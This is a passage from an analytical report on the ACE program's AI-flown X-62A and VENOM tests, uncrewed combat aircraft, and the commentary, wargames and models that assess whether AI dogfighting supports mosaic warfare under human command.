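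The Air Force and DARPA did not publish who won. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials refused to give the agents' win-loss ratio, citing national security. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general". On its program page, DARPA says the demonstrations continued in 2024 but gives no score. There is therefore no public result from real aircraft to compare with the 5–0 result from the AlphaDogfight Trials.

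Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described dogfighting as "the problem to solve" so that the teams could begin testing AI in flight, and did not regard winning as the main purpose. He said the lessons would apply to any task for an autonomous system. Those about safety and software testing probably do. It is less clear that the teams could learn about dividing a pilot's attention or directing other aircraft from flights that did not set out to test either.

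On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while an agent controlled it. Johns Hopkins APL presented the flight as a sign of ACE's progress in increasing trust. The flight showed that a senior official was willing to ride in the jet after weeks of preparation, but it did not measure a pilot's trust.

### New sensors and ordinary F-16s

The Test Pilot School kept using the X-62A after the dogfights. Aerospace America described one project, another test of flying, in which agents tried to evade missiles. Students watched the agents in simulators, selected at least five, and flew about six live trials. The crew took off manually and then started the agent from a tablet.

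The April 2026 tests addressed one of the main objections to the AlphaDogfight Trials, that the agents had perfect information about their opponent. In a project called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod, and an agent used the live data to intercept another aircraft. Kohler (2026) described the project for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The agent completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

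These tests were an advance because earlier ones had given the agents simulated target data. An intercept meant flying into a tactical position. Each intercept linked sensing to maneuver on a single aircraft, while a mosaic force would need to link them across several. Lockheed Martin, which made both the sensor and the agent, did not say whether any attempts failed, so its figure is a count, not a success rate. The company also said that delegating tasks to AI gives pilots more capacity for tactical information, but published no measurement of this.

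The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how many agents can fly together. VENOM, a joint project that the Air Force and DARPA began under ACE, is meant to remove this limit by converting standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an agent was flying one of the converted jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) shows a test pilot taking off in a converted jet on June 26.

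The VENOM flights tested agents' flying, with a pilot on board as a monitor. They matter for battle management because the Air Force will have several jets that agents can fly. Early tests with a group of these jets will be safer than tests with uncrewed aircraft, because a pilot in each jet can take over. But they will resemble the planned force less, since a single pilot in that force would be responsible for uncrewed aircraft.

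### Directing uncrewed aircraft

The Air Force has meanwhile started buying aircraft for a battle manager to direct. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program is for uncrewed aircraft that fight alongside crewed fighters. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force announced contracts to develop and produce the first generation, along with a competition among six suppliers of mission software.

The division of labor resembles ACE's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a human operator gives a basic direction, such as to take off. Mission autonomy software acts as the pilot and passes instructions to separate flight software, which keeps the aircraft flying safely. This separation has let developers move an AI pilot between aircraft and even replace one during a flight. A force with interchangeable parts needs this flexibility, but the person directing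 it may be commanding software whose behavior has just changed.

Air Force operators have tested some of the battle manager's command tasks. They used a rugged laptop to manage Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the CCA designs, from the ground, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. The laptop handled mission plans, autonomous taxiing and takeoff, and new tasks during the flight. These conditions were much easier than those ACE was meant to address, because an operator on the ground does not have to survive a dogfight or decide whether to trust the agent flying the operator's own jet.

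Other tests have moved closer to teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) described a Navy demonstration in California on December 11, 2025, as advancing coordination among several autonomous systems. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX* (2026) reported that an F-15EX flew with a Boeing MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft, during an exercise near Guam in the summer of 2026. A joint flight like this tests command if the fighter's crew chooses the other aircraft's tasks. To test ACE's idea, the crew must also have its own fight to manage.

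DARPA's next step is the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which covers beyond-visual-range combat, fought with missiles at distances where a pilot usually cannot see the opponent and has to rely on sensors. Judging whether an agent has made a good decision may therefore be harder than in a dogfight. AIR will use the VENOM jets to test several agents in live flight and then move to more complicated operations with several aircraft. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

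In its July 2026 announcement, DARPA kept ACE's original aim, saying the tests would prepare for human pilots to "command and orchestrate teams of autonomous, uncrewed aircraft". The announcement did not use the term "mosaic warfare", and AIR belongs to DARPA's Tactical Technology Office rather than the Strategic Technology Office, where the concept began. AIR's new manager is Patrick Highland, who led the 2022 trust experiment with nine pilots.

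## How have commentators judged the step from dogfights to mosaic warfare?

Most commentators accept that software can learn to dogfight, but they disagree about how much this helps a pilot to manage a battle and whether a mosaic force would work in a real war. DARPA paid for most of the detailed studies of the concept, and Patt, who helped to invent it, co-wrote one of them with Clark and colleagues. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited center for air power, credits Burns and Patt with coining the term "mosaic warfare". These studies are still useful evidence, especially where they report problems, because those findings go against DARPA's interests.

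### Does dogfighting skill carry over?

The simplest objection is that dogfights have become too rare to matter. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) called the contest's setting "an outdated battlefield". Price, the Navy squadron commander who wrote for The War Zone, called this argument "a tired one". He said the Navy still trains constantly for close combat because missiles sometimes miss and crews can end up near an enemy.

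For mosaic warfare, it matters more whether the skill transfers to other kinds of combat. Price thought some of it would, because he saw little difference between using a gun and using a missile. With either, a pilot has to track a target, judge the quality of the track and decide whether to shoot. He was "pretty confident" that an AI could take a valid missile shot faster than he could if it had the data his cockpit gave him. But he expected that supplying this data in a real fight would take considerable work. At long range, getting good data is much of the problem. His argument therefore supports the transfer of shooting skill better than the transfer of skill in finding and identifying targets. The X-62A's infrared intercepts in 2026 began to address his doubt, although they involved a single target aircraft.

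Analysts also disagree about how agents would handle surprises. In Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*, Metrick, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, wondered what an agent would do if the jet stalled or did not respond as expected. Ryan Tseng, Shield AI's chief executive, thought AI pilots should be "decisively better" than humans for much of the flight in any air combat mission. Tseng had a commercial reason for optimism because Shield AI had bought Heron in 2021, but even he expected the best teams to combine people and AI. Both men could be right, because an agent can win most of its fights and still handle a rare malfunction badly.

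Lifeboat Foundation's *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* (2022), an excerpt from a New Yorker article, reports that Heron's agent Falco had flown real drones 74 times without a crash. That record is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, because 74 safe flights are statistically compatible with a crash rate of up to about 4 percent.

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at Metrick's think tank, connected ACE to mosaic warfare differently, describing it in The New Yorker's *The Rise of A.I. Fighter Pilots* as part of an effort to "decompose our forces" into smaller and cheaper units. On this view, ACE matters because cheap aircraft need software to fly them, whether or not they ever dogfight. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be particularly useful as "sacrificial lambs" that draw enemy fire from human pilots.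 Such decoys would suit a mosaic force well, but they need little of the skill that the AlphaDogfight Trials tested.

### Trust or just confidence?

DARPA's goal for the trials, according to Javorsek, was to "earn the respect of a fighter pilot" and eventually of fighter pilots in general (DARPA, 2020). Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who commented on the final, seemed persuaded. He told viewers that "we trust what works" and that the AI worked in "this limited area, this specific scenario". His statement is close to calibrated trust because he specified where his trust applied.

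Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, shared DARPA's concern that people would trust A.I. too little. In an excerpt from the New Yorker article that forum user torbee reposted in *Rise of the machines*, he said that without trust "the human will always be watching the A.I." and thinking about taking over.

The opposite danger is trusting the AI more than the evidence justifies. Fortune (2024) reported that Air Force Secretary Kendall, after his hour-long flight in the X-62A, said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Kendall could probably see unpublished Air Force test results, so his judgment may have rested on more than the flight. But an hour of hard maneuvering tests how well an agent flies and reveals very little about whether it can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly or civilian one.

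The CSBA wargames give a clearer warning about trusting machines. Clark and colleagues organized them to compare a mosaic force with a traditional one, and partly to test whether commanders could trust a machine's plans. The participants quickly did, and tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". But the software was a simple stand-in that lacked the modeling a real system would need. The teams relied on its scores to choose between plans, although the scores were not a true measure of what the force could do.

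Clark and colleagues reported this as a caveat. As a remedy, they proposed that commanders examine the machine's plans closely at first and rely on them more as the system built up a track record. The software would also explain its plans, which some participants had asked for and the stand-in could not do. This is sensible, but a track record helps only if it comes from conditions like those of the next battle.

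Five years after the trials, Belfer Center (2025) still counted human trust among the limits on AI in military aviation, along with technical problems such as hallucinations. A hallucination usually means false information that a language model presents as true, so it is a more obvious risk for software that advises a battle manager than for an agent that only moves the controls.

### Can a pilot direct other aircraft under attack?

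The Mitchell Institute's study, *Restoring America's Military Competitiveness*, is the most favorable to the idea of a battle manager in a fighter. Deptula, Penney and colleagues (2019) argued that the newest fighters had already become "incredibly valuable battle managers" because they combine good sensors with computing power close to the fight. Decisions made there are faster than those made at a distant headquarters. But they also expected aircraft such as the F-35 to share their sensors without distracting the crew from its main duties. If those duties come first, the crew may have little attention left for directing other aircraft.

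Deptula and colleagues proposed to solve this with software that would assemble a picture of the battle, pass each aircraft only the information it needs and suggest decisions. DARPA wanted AlphaMosaic to provide this kind of help.

RAND's research suggests that the difficulty of moving from dogfights to mosaic warfare depends on the target. *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* simulated forces of many independent units. Splitting a force into smaller units let it act faster against simple targets that required few capabilities. Against more complex targets, splitting helped only with effective coordination among the units, which the researchers called a critical need for future investment. A pilot might therefore be able to manage several aircraft attacking simple targets separately long before managing a combined attack on an air defense network.

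Clark and colleagues also accepted that a commander and staff can review only a limited number of plans. They proposed having the control system divide a large force into cells, each with its own commander. A fighter pilot has no staff, so a pilot's cell would presumably have to be small.

### What happens when an enemy jams the network?

The people who developed mosaic warfare did not assume that communications would always work. Patt asked in JAPCC how a commander could align many small pieces "without perfect communications and without planning everything in advance", and answered, "It's really hard." Magnuson (2018) quoted Scott Swift, a retired admiral and former head of the US Pacific Fleet, as saying that windows of communication would open and close rapidly at times the commander could not control. Uncrewed systems would therefore have to act on their own when they lost contact.

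Clark and colleagues propose that units continue their assigned tasks if they lose contact, using their own sensors and predictive software to estimate what friendly units are doing. This would keep the force fighting, but a battle manager could not call off an attack by an aircraft that had lost contact.

Modern War Institute's *A Solution Desperately Seeking Problems* criticizes the Pentagon's use of Uber, the ride-sharing application, as an analogy for another plan to connect the services' sensors and weapons. According to the article, the analogy depends on assumptions that the Pentagon had not thoroughly investigated. Clark and colleagues used the same analogy for mosaic warfare, so the criticism partly applies to them. A military network may have to work while an enemy jams its communications and attacks its vehicles, which a ride-sharing service usually does not.

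Supporters rightly reply that mosaic warfare needs less connectivity than this criticism suggests. Deptula and colleagues called it a myth that everything in a mosaic force must stay connected all the time. Clark and colleagues proposed a control system that assigns tasks only to units it can contact. But they assumed in their wargames that at least one unit in each mosaic force could periodically communicate with its commander, so the games did not test a complete loss of contact.

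How much a force gains from its network also depends on its losses. *F-35 O-Ring Production Functions versus Mosaic Warfare* (Schimmelpfennig, 2021) makes the comparison using an O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model, a system works only if every part works. The same reasoning can be applied to the earlier example of three sensors, three decision-makers and three weapons, assuming that each part survives independently of the others and that the network either works completely or fails completely.

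| Chance that each part survives | Chance that at least one of three self-contained aircraft can attack | Chance that the linked force can attack if the network works | Network reliability needed to match the self-contained aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 92.1% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 33.0% | 67.0% | 49.3% |

In the first row, a self-contained aircraft works with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the chance that at least one of the three works is 1 − (1 − 0.729)³ = 0.980. The linked force needs at least one surviving part of each kind, which has a probability of (1 − 0.1³)³ = 0.997. When losses are light, the linked force does better only if its network is almost perfectly reliable, but after heavy losses it does better even with a network that works only half the time.

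### What the wargames and models found

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames set in about 2035. A traditional team planned operations much as US commanders do now. A mosaic team had a force of roughly equal total capability and a simplified version of the study's proposed control system. Units "bid" on each task according to how well they could perform it, and the system offered the commander three plans.

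The third and hardest game involved an enemy network of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. Both teams tried to attack across the region at once, but only the mosaic team achieved its objectives. It lost more units than the traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's. Its planners also issued orders faster.

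Some of this advantage may have come from how the games were set up. The mosaic team had more people, which may have helped it plan more actions at once. In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions by letting subordinate units make more of their own decisions. This suggests that part of the advantage came from delegation, which does not require a mosaic force.

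The games also could not test one of the concept's main claims, that its complexity would confuse an enemy, because the organizers scripted the enemy's actions instead of using a live opposing team. They measured complexity by the natural logarithm of the number of possible kill chains, and the mosaic force scored much higher. But a force of many interchangeable parts will score higher almost by definition. In the earlier example, the score would rise from ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to ln 27 ≈ 3.3 even if the enemy made no mistakes.

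The wargame organizers' most important assumption was that engineers had solved the problems of logistics, communications, machine control and autonomous systems. The results are therefore evidence that a mosaic force could be useful if it worked. Clark and colleagues left its technical feasibility to later studies.

A War on the Rocks article about a separate series of games also supported mosaic warfare, calling it "a viable way ahead" and urging the military to speed up its development. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office had run the games with Marine Corps University and an Army Reserve command. DARPA's involvement makes this weaker support than an independent test would be.

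RAND researchers Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) used a more abstract method in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*. They studied a standard game theory problem in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and the larger force wins each battlefield.

A small example shows why smaller units can help. Suppose each side has six units for three battlefields, and the side that takes more battlefields wins. One side must move its units in blocks of three, so it can choose only 3-3-0 or 6-0-0. The other side can move units singly and chooses 4-1-1, placing the group of four on a random battlefield. This allocation always beats 6-0-0, because it wins the two battlefields the opponent left empty, and it beats 3-3-0 two times in three. With 60 units each, moving in blocks of three would hardly restrict the first side.

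Grana and colleagues likewise found that the mosaic force's advantage shrank as the forces grew, though it persisted at any size if the forces had several capabilities that mattered differently on different battlefields. The result is somewhat encouraging for a pilot with a handful of aircraft, since small forces benefit most. But the game left out much of what makes a mosaic force difficult to run, and they recommended more realistic versions.

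### Could the Pentagon buy and maintain a mosaic force?

The cost of a mosaic force remains uncertain. Deptula and colleagues acknowledged that many types of aircraft would require many types of spare parts, equipment and training, although smaller and simpler aircraft might be easier to repair. They recommended a detailed comparison of cost and effectiveness with the existing force, but before anyone had made it, they concluded that the advantages of a mosaic force "far outweigh" the challenges.

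The supporters also differed about what the Pentagon should give up. Deptula and colleagues wanted it to keep its current forces and programs while adding mosaic systems. Clark and colleagues thought it could pay for many small units by retiring or canceling a small fraction of its large ones. Keeping the current forces and programs avoids a gap in capability but costs more at the start.

Moving and supplying the force would add to the cost. O'Donoughue and colleagues compared mosaic warfare to the human immune system, which adapts to new threats and survives the loss of individual cells, partly through sheer numbers. They warned that relying on numbers might make a mosaic force inefficient. Unlike the immune system, which defends its own body, US forces would often have to travel a long way to fight.

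RAND ran a game in which players acquired a mosaic force under the Pentagon's buying rules. *Acquiring a Mosaic Force* (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the Pentagon could already field individual systems quickly, but that its fast methods were mostly exceptions to the normal process and probably could not deliver a whole mosaic force fast enough. The players then tried a new office with more central authority. It could make divisive decisions more easily, but it risked introducing systems faster than the services could train people to use and maintain them.

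The Navy's missile defense project offers a cheaper model. According to O'Donoughue and colleagues, it spent only about $35 million a year on research and testing to connect systems that other programs paid for. It continued after one of its five original programs was cancelled. But the Navy did not declare the first component operational until 2014, after 18 years of work.

### What would the human still decide?

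Price estimated in The War Zone that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to use the gun. A battle manager directing several aircraft cannot review each shot in that time, so any human decision about force has to come earlier. In the CSBA wargames, by contrast, each turn represented two to six hours, so commanders had time to choose the tasks, their priority and the acceptable risk, and then approve a plan.

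Strauss (2024) reported in *Up to Speed* that Air Force officials have promised that humans will always provide oversight when weapons are involved, rather than only general direction, and gave the X-62A's safety pilots as an example. But a battle manager would oversee several aircraft from a distance and might lose contact with them, whereas a safety pilot watches one agent from inside the same jet.

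O'Donoughue and colleagues suggested that early mosaic forces might include crewed aircraft so that an algorithm could not use weapons. This would leave the decision to fire with a person, but an enemy could then stop the uncrewed aircraft from firing by jamming their links.

US policy allows either arrangement. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. Critics want firmer limits. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, as well as those that target people. The first proposed ban is relevant to agents trained by reinforcement learning, because DARPA expected pilots to find them hard to predict.

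Supporters can reply that militaries already use weapons that act on their own after launch, such as the laser-guided bombs that the New Yorker article mentions. Someone who drops a guided bomb has normally chosen the target, but a battle manager who tells an agent to clear an area of enemy fighters has chosen a type of target and left the agent to decide which aircraft belong to it.

Many supporters of mosaic warfare also want people to keep an important role, though often for military reasons. At a Mitchell Institute workshop in July 2019, Air Force operators, technologists and defense officials agreed that humans handle ambiguity well and can surprise an enemy, and Deptula and colleagues used this to argue for human involvement. This argument is a weaker protection than a moral or legal rule because it would become less convincing if software got better at the same things. Clark and colleagues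 already expected that the control system might eventually issue orders itself once a commander had approved the plan.

In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, Air Force headquarters asked how a mosaic force fighting alongside allies would account for different countries' rules of engagement, and what legally determines an autonomous system's nationality. A sensor from one country might find a target, a pilot from another select it, and an uncrewed aircraft from a third fire. The third country's rules might forbid the attack, so the control system would have to check them before offering the pilot that combination.
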